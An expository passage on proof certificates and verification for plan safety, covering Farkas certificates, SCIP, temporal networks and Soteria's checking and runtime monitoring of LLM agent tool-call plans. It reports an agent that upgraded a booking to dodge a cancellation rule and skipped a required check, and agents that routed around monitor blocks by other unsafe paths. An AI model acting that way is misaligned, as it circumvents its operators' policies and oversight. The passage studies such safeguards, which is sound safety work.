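A safety violation is a strict inequality, g > 0, while the lemma uses non-strict ones (≤). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) handles this by ruling out violations of at least a fixed size. In its example, two quantities are at most 1/4 each, and a violation of at least 1/12 would need their sum to be at least 7/12. Adding the three inequalities gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12. This certificate doesn't cover smaller violations, but a checker that tracks strict inequalities can rule them out too, because any violation needs a sum above 1/2, and adding the inequalities with the same weights then gives the contradiction 0 < 0.

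For nonlinear constraints, *Certificates of infeasibility via nonsmooth optimization* (Fendl, Neumaier and Schichl, 2015) also builds certificates from weighted sums, but the weights are harder to find.

### Proofs found by search and checked without it

Many rules in a plan are logical, such as "the vehicle uses the lift or the ramp". This rule is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. If all but one are false, the last must be true. Unit propagation applies this inference repeatedly, and is bound tightening on variables that can only be 0 or 1. For example, "a or b or not c" becomes a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1, so if a = 0 and c = 1, then b must be 1.

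Like other tightening, unit propagation can miss conflicts. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", but propagation cannot start because every clause still has two open conditions. Farkas weights can't prove this conflict either, since a = b = 1/2 satisfies all four clauses when they are written as linear constraints.

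A solver can search and then record what it learned. Here the proof needs only one extra clause, "a". To check it, a program assumes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so a must be true. Once "a" is added, the last two clauses lead to a contradiction in the same way. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) describes this check, which is called reverse unit propagation. It allows a program to add a clause if assuming the clause is false leads to a contradiction through propagation.

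Recording these clauses as a solver works is called proof logging. Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues point out in *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) that a constraint solver often detects that a value is forced, but reconstructing the reasons would take a lot of computation. The solver can then log the inference without a justification, and the proof checker works out the details.

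Certificates for whole-number constraints also include rounding and cases. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced a format for them, VIPR, in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016). One of their examples has whole numbers x and y and three constraints: 2x + 3y ≥ 1, 3x − 4y ≤ 2 and −x + 6y ≤ 3. The fractions x = 0.5 and y = 0.2 satisfy all three, so a weighted sum alone cannot refute them. The certificate uses these cases:

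| Case | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 2x + 3y is at most 0, not 1 |
| x ≤ 0, y ≥ 1 | −x + 6y is at least 6, not 3 |
| x ≥ 1 | 3x − 4y ≤ 2 gives y ≥ 1/4, so y ≥ 1; the second and third constraints then contradict this |

A solver had to find which cases to distinguish, but the checker only confirms the arithmetic in each case and verifies that the cases together cover every whole number.

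When the planner must supply its own proof, it can search for any length of time, using any heuristic or learned model, while the checker stays small and doesn't search. But if the planner finds a safe plan without a proof, the checker may have to return "undecided". An adversarial or faulty planner cannot get an unsafe plan accepted with a bad proof, but it can slow the checker down with a long one, so the checker needs a limit on proof length.

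The checker must also use its own copy of the constraints. Otherwise the planner could submit a correct proof about an easier problem. If the planner rewrites the constraints to make them easier to solve, it has to prove that the new version is equivalent to the original or at least does not exclude any violation. *RPX* (2026) provides certificates for such rewriting by AI agents, for linear models in which some variables are whole numbers. These certificates cover the relation between two numerical models, so separate validation is needed to show that either model matches a requirement written in ordinary language.

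### Why proofs can be long

Suppose a plan must put three pallets into two slots, with no two pallets in the same slot. For one slot, let p, q and r each be 1 if that pallet is in the slot and 0 otherwise. Adding the constraints p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1 and then halving the result gives p + q + r ≤ 1.5, as in the bridge example. Since the variables are whole numbers, their sum is at most 1. The two slots can therefore hold at most two pallets, so the plan is impossible.

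Proofs that n + 1 pallets cannot fit in n slots, one per slot, stay reasonably short when the rules allow adding and rounding inequalities. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that they grow exponentially when the rules only allow deriving clauses, without introducing new variables. *PBLean* (2026) gives this as one reason for the VeriPB format, which lets solvers add inequalities, divide them and round the results, and use reverse unit propagation. Stronger rules help with particular problems, but probably no set of rules keeps every proof short. If one did, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and few researchers expect that.

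### Certified propagation in SCIP

Most solvers for linear constraints with whole-number variables use floating-point arithmetic and accept small errors. SCIP also has a numerically exact mode, and *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) adds certified bound tightening to it. Using exact fractions throughout would be slow, so the solver tightens bounds in floating-point arithmetic with outward rounding. For a constraint aᵀx ≥ b, it stores the largest value that aᵀx can take within the current variable bounds and rounds every update upward.

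For each tightened bound, the certificate lists the constraint, the variable bounds used and their weights. If the variable must be a whole number, another line may round the bound. SCIP also reuses Farkas proofs. When it finds part of its search infeasible, it adds the proof's weighted sum as a new constraint. Propagation on that constraint can rule out other parts of the search without solving another linear program. Safe rounding makes these sums slightly different from the exact ones, so a separate program later uses the variables' bounds to correct their certificates.

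Borst and colleagues tested this on 132 problems from MIPLIB 2017, with three random seeds each. Tightening reduced average running time by 11.6%, and reusing Farkas proofs reduced it by a further 13.4%, for a total of 23.4%. The number of runs solved within two hours rose from 135 to 150. In a comparable floating-point version, the two techniques reduced running time by 44.5%. The exact solver gained less partly because it cannot treat a near-contradiction as a contradiction.

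These times don't include writing certificates. Eifler and Gleixner measured the extra time for an earlier version in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023). On 49 problems, writing certificates raised the average solving time by 47.1%, from 622 to 914 seconds. Correcting the certificates took another 26 seconds, and checking them took 40, less than a twentieth of the time needed to find and record the proofs. The total overhead was 57.7%.

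The exact mode became available to ordinary users in SCIP 10, which Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) describe in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. In their tests, the exact mode solved 161 of 350 runs, compared with 342 for the default solver, and was about ten times slower. Much of the gap comes from features that the exact mode lacks. When both modes use the same features, the exact mode is about three to four times slower.

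SCIP simplifies the constraints before it starts solving, and its certificate covers only the simplified problem. If a bug in the simplification removed a real violation, the certificate would still pass. A separate method can certify the simplification for problems with integer data and only 0–1 variables. For other problems, a safety checker would need to turn the simplification off.

### Who checks the checker

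A proof checker is much smaller than a solver, but it can still have bugs. Some researchers prove their checkers correct with a theorem prover, a proof-checking program such as PVS. VIPR has an ordinary checker in C++ and another verified in the theorem prover HOL4. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023) instead translate a VIPR certificate into a logical formula for other solvers to check, and formally verify that the formula is equivalent to the certificate's logic.

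VeriPB proofs go through two programs. The first fills in omitted steps, and a verified program called CakePB then checks the expanded proof. Under the instructions for building solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a result counts only if both programs accept it. *PBLean* uses the theorem prover Lean both to check VeriPB proofs and to prove that the constraints correctly encode the original problem, so the result is a theorem about that problem and not only about its encoding.

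The tools for neural networks are less mature. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker built into Marabou, a solver that verifies networks, uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a replacement that relies on Farkas' lemma and is the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Another approach is to verify the bound propagation itself. *TorchLean* (2026) includes interval propagation for networks with a soundness proof in Lean, but its reimplementation of the strongest methods, including those with splitting, is unfinished. All of these proofs account for rounding in the deployed network only if the formal model includes it.

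Marabou's proofs can become large. Many units in a network output f = max(b, 0), and Marabou splits on whether b is positive or negative. The proof is a tree of cases with a set of Farkas weights for each final case. Some tightening steps, such as inferring b ≤ 5 from f ≤ 5, are not linear and need their own rule. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found an average of about 302,000 sets of weights per proof for a group of collision-avoidance networks. Of 180 queries on these networks, 57 ran out of memory at 16 GB.

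Isac and colleagues shorten the proofs by tracing which tightening steps each contradiction uses and discarding the rest. They then remove steps that the contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if a weighted sum proves 0 ≤ −2 and replacing a tightened bound with the original one changes this to 0 ≤ −1, the result is still a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need that tightening step. On six sets of problems, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and added 7% to 20% to verification time. For the collision-avoidance networks, average proof-checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds.

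Checking a proof can take longer than verification. On a set of image classifiers, checking originally took 1,633 seconds on average, while verification took 1,278. If a planner sends such a proof to a checker moments before acting, the check may not finish in time, even if the proof is correct.

### From a conflict to a repair

Constraints with non-zero weights in a Farkas certificate conflict with one another regardless of the rest of the plan. If the bridge plan also had two hundred constraints on routes and batteries, their weights could all be zero. In that case, changing only a route or battery could not resolve the conflict.

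The certificate may still include more constraints than necessary. An irreducible infeasible subsystem is a conflicting set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed. The four bridge and delivery constraints form one. To find such a set, a program can remove each constraint in turn, test whether the rest still conflict, and restore the constraint if they don't. For linear constraints, this requires solving one linear program per constraint, with no splitting. SCIP 10 includes this method. Hojny and colleagues caution that a problem may have many irreducible sets and that the one found may not be the smallest.

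When tightening the bounds produced the contradiction, the program can trace it back through the steps to the starting bounds and constraints. Witzig and colleagues describe solvers that do this with a graph whose arrows lead from each bound to the bounds derived from it. People may need to see the steps as well as the final list. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) uses solver proofs to provide these steps and ties each propagation step to a single constraint.

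The weights also show how large a repair must be. The bridge plan misses feasibility by 0.1. The delivery has weight 1, so reducing it by 0.1 tonnes, to 1.5, is enough. Each bridge limit has weight 1/2, so raising one by 0.2 would also work, but these limits are hard constraints that the planner can't change. The planner could deliver less, or schedule two of the vehicles so that they never meet on the bridge, which removes one of the constraints. It then has to run the check again, because the plan may contain other conflicts.

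A planner can also reuse an infeasibility proof to reject later plans. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) records the assumptions each Farkas certificate depends on and derives a clause that rules out their combination. If those assumptions are the planner's choices, the planner can store the clause and skip every later plan that makes the same choices, as long as the other constraints stay the same.

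A proof of safety assumes a violation and shows that it conflicts with the model. The weights show which input ranges the proof depends on. If the bounds on floor friction have zero weight and no earlier step of the proof used them, the plan remains safe within the model when the friction range changes. If they have positive weight, the planner needs a new proof when a sensor reading falls outside the range.

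## Schedules, rules and tool-call plans

Tightening did not detect the conflict in the bridge plan, but for some kinds of constraint, propagation always determines whether there is a conflict. These kinds include simple limits on timing and rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", both of which are common in plans.

### Schedules as graphs

A simple temporal network consists of events and limits on the time between pairs of events. Each limit has the form xⱼ − xᵢ ≤ δ. Minimum times fit this form too, because "at least 3 hours from start to end" means start − end ≤ −3. To express clock times, the network includes an extra event z at time 0, so a deadline at hour 12 becomes end − z ≤ 12.

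*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) represents limits on the time between events as a graph. Each limit xⱼ − xᵢ ≤ δ becomes an arrow of length δ from event i to event j, and the length may be negative. The lengths along a path add up to a limit on the time between its first and last events. If event B comes at most 30 minutes after event A, and event C at most 40 minutes after B, then C comes at most 70 minutes after A. The shortest path from one event to another therefore gives the tightest limit on the time between them.

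Suppose a robot has 6 hours in total to clean for at least 3 hours and then charge for at least 4. Let s be the time it starts cleaning, m the time it switches to charging, and e the time it finishes.

| Requirement | Limit | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| cleaning takes at least 3 hours | s − m ≤ −3 | m to s, length −3 |
| charging takes at least 4 hours | m − e ≤ −4 | e to m, length −4 |
| 6 hours in all | e − s ≤ 6 | s to e, length 6 |

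The arrows form a cycle of length 6 − 4 − 3 = −1. Adding the three limits cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1, so no schedule can meet all three. Any negative cycle proves a conflict in the same way.

The test is complete because a schedule exists whenever no cycle is negative. In that case, going round a cycle never shortens a path, so each event j has a shortest distance dⱼ from z (assuming that every event has some deadline). For any arrow from i to j with length δ, the shortest path to i followed by the arrow is a path to j, so dⱼ ≤ dᵢ + δ, which is the limit the arrow stands for. Scheduling each event j at time dⱼ therefore satisfies all the limits. This is the latest possible schedule, and the distances back to z give the earliest. The checker can justify either answer with a short certificate, which is a negative cycle if the limits conflict and a schedule otherwise.

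A program can find the distances by keeping a table of the best known limit for each pair of events. For each event k in turn, it checks whether going through k shortens the path between any two others. This is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which takes about n³ steps for n events. It propagates bounds on the differences between event times as well as on the times themselves.

*The Dynamic Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, 2013) includes an example trip that shows what the differences add. A traveller leaves New York after 4 p.m. on 8 June and returns by 10 p.m. on 18 June. She is away for at most 7 days, stays in Rome for at least 5, and flies back in at most 7 hours. Counting from noon on 8 June, her departure from New York and her arrival in Rome can each be anywhere from hour 4 to hour 130. The table also limits the outward journey to 48 hours,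 which follows from the 7 days away and the 5 in Rome. A box holds only the separate ranges, so it would still allow a departure at hour 4 with an arrival at hour 130.

*Quantitative Temporal Reasoning in Planning Problems* (Hunsberger, 2004) explains that a new limit fits a consistent network unless it closes a negative cycle, which a planner can check by looking at one table entry. If the traveller wanted to spend at least 50 hours on the way to Rome, the new arrow of length −50 and the existing limit of 48 would form a cycle of length −2. When a new limit fits, updating the table takes about n² steps. A planner can also leave the exact times open at first, then choose any time in an event's remaining window, update the table and continue. Dechter and colleagues prove that it never has to undo a choice.

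If the checker only needs to know whether a schedule exists, one range per event is enough. At the fixpoint, the upper ends of all the ranges satisfy every limit together, because otherwise some limit could lower one of them further. But tightening was slow, taking about 10⁸ steps to refute x < y and y < x. *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* describes the Bellman–Ford algorithm as this kind of propagation with a cutoff that depends on the number of events. A shortest path doesn't visit any event twice, so with n events, including z, all bounds settle within n − 1 rounds. If a bound still changes in round n, the graph has a negative cycle. With x, y and z, the checker finds the conflict in the third round.

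### Rules and trees

Suppose a company has the rule "if a file contains personal data and the recipient is outside the company, the message needs consent". This is a Horn clause, a rule with any number of conditions but at most one conclusion. If a and b stand for the two conditions and c for the conclusion, each 1 when true and 0 when false, the rule becomes c ≥ a + b − 1. Prohibitions such as "never send a message that needs consent and has none" are also Horn clauses, with no conclusion.

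Unit propagation starts from the known facts and repeatedly adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold. Each rule adds its conclusion at most once, so the process ends quickly. If the derived facts break a prohibition, the rules and facts cannot all hold. If they don't, setting every other fact to false satisfies all the rules, because each rule then has either a true conclusion or a false condition. Propagation therefore finds every conflict in this class.

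Horn clauses and simple schedules both have this property because, once the bounds stop changing, at least one corner of the box is a solution. For Horn clauses, it is the corner with every fact at its lower bound. For simple schedules, putting every event at its earliest time gives a solution, and so does putting every event at its latest.

A rule with alternatives in its conclusion, such as "the message needs approval from a manager or a lawyer", is outside the class. If both approvals are still undecided, the lower corner sets both to false, which breaks the rule. The four clauses on which unit propagation failed in the previous section include one such rule, "a or b".

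Problems whose constraints form a tree can also be solved without search. Each constraint connects two variables, and the connections contain no loop. The checker picks one variable as the root and works inwards from the outermost variables, keeping only the values that have a permitted partner in every neighbouring variable further out. If the root has a value left, the checker chooses it and works outwards, choosing a permitted partner in each neighbouring variable. Every remaining value has these partners, so the checker never has to backtrack. Eugene Freuder published this result in 1982.

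Propagation can miss a conflict if the checker stores only a range for each variable instead of the exact set of remaining values. Suppose the permitted pairs (x, y) are (0, 2), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 2), while other rules limit x to 0 or 4 and y to 1 or 3. No pair satisfies all the rules. But if the checker stores only the ranges [0, 4] for x and [1, 3] for y, each end of a range has a permitted partner inside the other range, so the checker can't narrow either one. With exact sets, it removes both values of x, because both need y = 2, which the other rules exclude. Limits on time differences don't leave gaps like these, so ranges are exact for them.

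### Either-or choices and shared machines

Two jobs on one machine cannot overlap, so one must end before the other starts. If the plan leaves their order open, this is an either-or constraint. Tsamardinos, Vidal and Pollack give another example, an action that takes either 5 to 10 minutes or 20 to 25. They note that checking consistency is NP-complete for networks with such alternatives but takes polynomial time if every limit is a single interval. According to Dechter and colleagues, two intervals per limit are enough to make the problem NP-hard.

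The main example is about two commuters. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20 and travelled either by car, in 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, in at least 60. Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10, after either 20 to 30 minutes by car or 40 to 50 in a carpool. John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Choosing one option for each man gives four simple networks. Three are consistent, but the network with John on the bus and Fred in the carpool has a negative cycle. John would arrive at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would leave no earlier than 7:50 and arrive no earlier than 8:30, which contradicts his arrival by 8:10.

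Checking the four networks separately is splitting. With e either-or constraints and k options for each, there may be kᵉ networks to check. A checker that doesn't search has to look for conflicts before choosing between the options, and it can easily miss conflicts that way.

Suppose three two-hour jobs must run on one machine in a five-hour window, so each can start between hour 0 and hour 3. Any two of them fit if one starts at hour 0 and the other at hour 3, so a checker that considers two jobs at a time cannot tighten either job's range of start times. Adding up all three durations shows that the plan is impossible, because the jobs need six hours, and the certificate is the single line 2 + 2 + 2 > 5.

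Checking three events at a time would also find this conflict, but it can miss conflicts among more events. Dechter and colleagues give an example equivalent to scheduling four deliveries in three hourly slots, with no two in the same slot. Any three deliveries fit, so checking every group of three finds no conflict. Counting the deliveries and slots is enough to show that the plan is impossible. In early experiments on random problems with five to seven variables, checking groups of three always gave the exact ranges, but Dechter and colleagues thought larger tests were needed.

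In constraint programming, a global constraint is a condition on many variables that has its own propagation rule. A simple rule for jobs on one machine checks every window from some job's earliest start to some job's deadline. If the jobs that must run entirely inside a window need more time than it contains, the plan is impossible. For n jobs there are at most n² windows, so the rule needs no search.

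This rule can miss conflicts that a pairwise check finds. Suppose a three-hour job must run without interruption between hours 0 and 5, and a one-hour job occupies the machine from hour 2 to hour 3. The jobs need only four of the five hours, but the long one fits neither before nor after the short one. A checker can run both tests, but some plans will remain undecided. Scheduling uninterrupted jobs with individual start times and deadlines on one machine is NP-complete, so probably no fast test catches every conflict.

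### When the world sets the durations

A consistent network is enough only if the planner controls all of the times. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) represents an action of uncertain duration as a contingent link. The agent starts the action but only observes when it ends, and the duration lies between a lower and an upper bound.

Hunsberger uses a contingent link of 2 to 9 hours in a small example. Suppose this link is the journey of a truck that leaves at hour 0 with chilled food. The warehouse has to switch on a cold store, which may run for at most 5 hours before the truck arrives. The network is consistent because the store could go on at hour 2 and the truck could arrive at hour 7. But if the store goes on at hour 2 and the truck arrives at hour 8, the store runs empty for 6 hours, which breaks the limit. The safe rule is to wait until hour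 4 unless the truck arrives first, because the journey can take up to 9 hours and the store may run empty for only 5.

Adding one requirement to this example shows the difference between strong controllability, where one fixed time must work for every possible duration; dynamic controllability, where the choice of time can depend on what has happened so far; and weak controllability, where every duration is known in advance.

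| Further requirement | Strong | Dynamic | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes, hour 4 | yes | yes |
| store on no later than 1 hour after arrival | no | yes | yes |
| store on at least 1 hour before arrival | no | no | yes |

All three networks are consistent, including the last one, which no planner can carry out safely without knowing the arrival time. The truck may arrive at hour 2, so the store must be on by hour 1. But the truck may also arrive at hour 9, so the warehouse must wait until hour 4 to turn the store on unless the truck has already come. The truck cannot have come by hour 1, so the two requirements conflict.

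A program can find this contradiction by tightening. *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* adds two labelled arrows to the graph for each contingent link, one for its shortest duration and one for its longest. Combining the longest journey with the 5-hour limit gives the wait until hour 4, and combining the shortest journey with the 1-hour requirement gives the deadline at hour 1. The wait and the deadline form a cycle of length 1 − 4 = −3, which reveals the contradiction. Ordinary tightening would treat the truck's arrival as the planner's choice and keep only the arrival times that suit the plan.

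Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) found, unexpectedly, that checking dynamic controllability is tractable. Their algorithm also rejects a network if the other limits shrink the range of a contingent duration. The vehicle's plan was rejected earlier by the same inference, when tightening ruled out some braking rates that the planner couldn't control. The number of rounds the algorithm needed could grow with the size of the numbers, as in ordinary tightening. *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* replaced that dependence with a cutoff of N² + NK + K rounds for N events and K contingent links. According to Hunsberger in 2013, the fastest check took about N⁴ steps.

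A fast propagation rule still needs a correct proof. In *Fixing the Semantics for Dynamic Controllability*, Hunsberger found a counterexample showing that some inference rules in the 2001 algorithm were not sound. The rules depended on exactly what a planner may observe before it acts, and the original definition of a dynamic strategy did not support them, so he strengthened that definition.

Combining uncertain durations with either-or or conditional constraints makes the check much harder. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) proves that dynamic controllability is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, includes all of NP and probably much more.

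### A tool-call plan in Soteria

An agent built on a large language model also acts, observes the result and then chooses its next step. Its actions are often tool calls, which are requests to other software, for instance to look up or cancel a booking. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a plan of tool calls before the agent makes any of them. Each tool has a contract that specifies the conditions its inputs must meet and the guarantees on its output. Policy rules restrict the order of the calls and the data that passes between them.

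The language model writes its plan in a small programming language, as a graph of states connected by tool calls and conditions. He and colleagues use a plan for cancelling an airline booking as their main example:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate h, the number of hours since booking.
3. If h ≤ 24, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse the request.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The airline's policy allows this cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent confirms that the customer has not flown any of the flights. The plan meets the time limit but has no step that checks whether any flights have been flown.

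Soteria carries the constraints established at each state forward through the plan. After step 2, these include the guarantees in the first two tools' contracts. The branch to step 4 adds h ≤ 24, and the other branch adds h > 24. When the plan reaches the cancellation, the upper bound on h is therefore 24, whatever value the tool returns. This propagation requires neither test bookings nor search.

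The missing check could also be expressed as a bound. Let f be 1 if the agent has confirmed that no flight has been flown, and 0 otherwise. Only the tool that checks for flown flights can raise f, and the plan never calls it, so f still has the range [0, 0] at step 4. The policy requires f ≥ 1 at that step. Bound propagation would therefore prove that every run that reaches the cancellation breaks the policy.

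Soteria itself uses propagation only to build the conditions at each state. It gives the checks to Dafny, a program verifier that uses the solver Z3. Dafny has to prove three things:

- every tool call satisfies that tool's contract;
- the plan can reach every state and never gets stuck in one;
- every complete run follows the policy.

For the policy, Soteria adds a record of tool calls, including their order, inputs and results, to the formulas. At the end of the cancellation plan, this record contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. Dafny reports an error, and Soteria sends a description of it to the language model, which tries to repair the plan.

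Z3 may search through cases, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not finish. They limit it to 10 seconds per state. They also reject plans with loops, so that every plan has a finite sequence of states to check. If the language model has not produced a fully verified plan after eight retries, Soteria normally continues with the best partly verified one and relies on checks during execution. A strict mode runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan does not permit at that point.

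A solver can prove more here than ranges can. In a fuller version of the plan, customers with business-class tickets can also cancel after 24 hours. Two routes lead to the cancellation, one with h ≤ 24 and one with a business-class ticket, and Soteria joins the two conditions with "or". A single box would have to cover both routes, so it would allow any h with any ticket, including an economy ticket bought a week ago. With that box, the checker could no longer prove that the customer meets at least one of the conditions. Splitting the check by route would solve this, but the number of routes can double with every branch.

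### The runtime monitor

The plan check's guarantee holds only if the agent follows the plan. In its usual mode, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps but lets it choose any tool. A monitor checks each call just before it runs and blocks it if it would break a rule. The monitor doesn't need a solver because the earlier calls and their results are already known. For the cancellation rule, it searches the record for an earlier check of the same reservation that found no flown flights. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can confirm these only at the end of the task, whereas the plan check can confirm in advance that every successful route includes the action.

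He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, which covered airline bookings, retail orders and longer jobs with files and documents. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Soteria had no rule violations with any of these models. They compared it with an agent without safeguards, a language model that judges each action, and two rule-based monitors. The best of these alternatives avoided violations on 93% of the tasks in a benchmark, a figure that includes tasks it failed to complete.

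Ordinary benchmarks can miss violations, as one did in a run without safeguards. The agent upgraded one of two bookings to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The benchmark gave full credit because both bookings were cancelled at the end, as the user wanted.

Most of Soteria's reduction in violations comes from the monitor, as He and colleagues found by adding the components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. Each cell gives the number of violations and the share of tasks without any.

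| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| plan without verification | 13; 74% | 27; 54% |
| with verification | 10; 80% | 24; 56% |
| with reusable sub-plans as well | 12; 80% | 22; 58% |
| with the monitor as well | 0; 100% | 0; 100% |

Verification and sub-plans together prevented one violation with GPT-5.4-mini and five with Gemini. The monitor prevented the remaining 12 with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini. Verifying a plan therefore gave little protection when the agent could ignore it.

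Plans may help more with completing the task. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. These results come from one attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the monitor AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more in long conversations, because it makes a new plan at each turn. With Opus, an airline task cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards.

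The perfect record applies only to the rules He and colleagues wrote down. A language model drafted them from the policy documents, and people then checked each clause and added missing rules. The three benchmarks needed 98 rules, and each set took a few hours. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The monitor enforces the same rules they used to count violations, so a low count was almost certain. Neither Dafny nor the monitor would detect a translation error that left out part of the policy.

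### Other systems for checking agents

Most related systems check actions during execution. Those that He and colleagues describe include AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, the two rule-based monitors in their tests, and Agent-C, which adds constraints on order and data flow. ProbGuard tries to predict violations with a probabilistic model learned from data, so its warnings are estimates, not proofs. VeriPlan checks schedules in advance, as Soteria does, but its plans are fixed sequences without branches. It uses the model checker PRISM, a program that tests whether a formal model satisfies a requirement, and doesn't monitor the agent afterwards.

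In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. They found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and useful for completing tasks.

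In one study of what has been called the verifier tax, safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents found other unsafe routes. In Soteria's tests, adding the monitor raised the share of airline tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini. A blocked agent in Soteria can turn to the plan for a permitted next step, which may explain the difference between the two studies. However, the studies used different benchmarks and rules, and nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same monitor to agents with and without a plan.

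Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The verifier tax rests on a single study, and they call for independent replication.

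## Nonlinear constraints and the loss of precision

Bounds alone settle every case for simple schedules and Horn clauses, but they rarely do so for formulas with products, squares, quotients or sines. In the earlier warehouse vehicle example, one formula put the stopping distance in [1.08, 1.87] m, while an equivalent formula gave the wider interval [0.82, 2.32] m.

### The dependency problem

A smaller example is x(1 − x) with x in [0, 1]. The power that reaches a heater through a long cable is proportional to this product, where x is the heater's share of the voltage and 1 − x is the cable's. The interval rules put both factors, and therefore their product, in [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25], with the maximum at x = 1/2. If a hard constraint limits the value to 0.3, every outcome complies, but the checker cannot prove it.

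To reach the computed maximum of 1, x would have to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. Interval analysts call this the dependency problem. A repeated variable does not always make the computed range too wide. The vehicle's first formula, 0.3v + v²/(2a), contains v twice, but both terms are largest at the highest speed, so the range is exact.

Equal formulas can therefore give very different ranges:

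| Formula | Computed range for x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | [0, 0.25] |

Factoring never widens a range, because the interval for x(y + z) always lies inside the one for xy + xz, as Daumas and colleagues note. The interval for x(y + z) is exact because x occurs only once. Reducing the number of occurrences by hand is impractical for large formulas. *On Dense Tetrahedra in Binary Sphere Packings* (2025) used a program to factor, step by step, polynomials containing 18,343 occurrences of variables.

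Moore proved in 1966 that the interval rules give the exact range if the formula is continuous on the box and each variable occurs at most once. Two parts of such a formula share no variable, so any value of one can occur with any value of the other. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* explains that the rules then describe the real dependence between the quantities. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* shows that continuity matters too, using the square of 1/x on a range that contains zero. If x lies in [−1, 2], the rules give all real numbers as the range of 1/x and so all non-negative numbers as the range of its square, although the square is never below 1/4.

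Some formulas cannot be rewritten so that each variable appears only once. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) gives the example x·eˣ. Monotonicity can help find the exact range of such a formula. The slope of x·eˣ is (1 + x)eˣ, which is never negative on [−1, 0], so the exact range runs from the value at −1 to the value at 0. After rounding outward, that is [−0.37, 0], while the interval rules give [−1, 0].

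The checker can test for monotonicity by computing an interval for the slope. This fixes the loose bound on the vehicle's second formula, (v + 0.3a)²/(2a) − 0.045a. Its slope in v is (v + 0.3a)/a, which is positive. Its slope in a is (v + 0.3a)(0.3a − v)/(2a²) − 0.045, which is negative because 0.3a − v lies in [−1.6, −0.9]. The longest stopping distance is therefore at v = 2.2 and a = 2, where the formula gives 1.87 m. Earlier, the checker had to split the braking range to prove this plan safe for an obstacle at 2.0 m, but now it only needs to find the signs of two slopes and evaluate the formula once.

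The test fails for x(1 − x), because its slope, 1 − 2x, lies in [−1, 1] and changes sign. The checker can still use the slope in the mean value form,

f(c) + f′(X)·(X − c),

where c is the midpoint of the range X and f′(X) is an interval that contains every slope on X. On [0, 1] this gives [−0.25, 0.75], which has a better upper bound than the interval rules and a worse lower one. The advantage appears on narrow ranges. On [0.4, 0.6], the interval rules overestimate the maximum by 0.11 and the mean value form by 0.02. On [0.49, 0.51], a tenth as wide, the first error falls to 0.0101 and the second to 0.0002. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) uses this form and lists others, including affine arithmetic and Taylor models.

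### Linear relaxations

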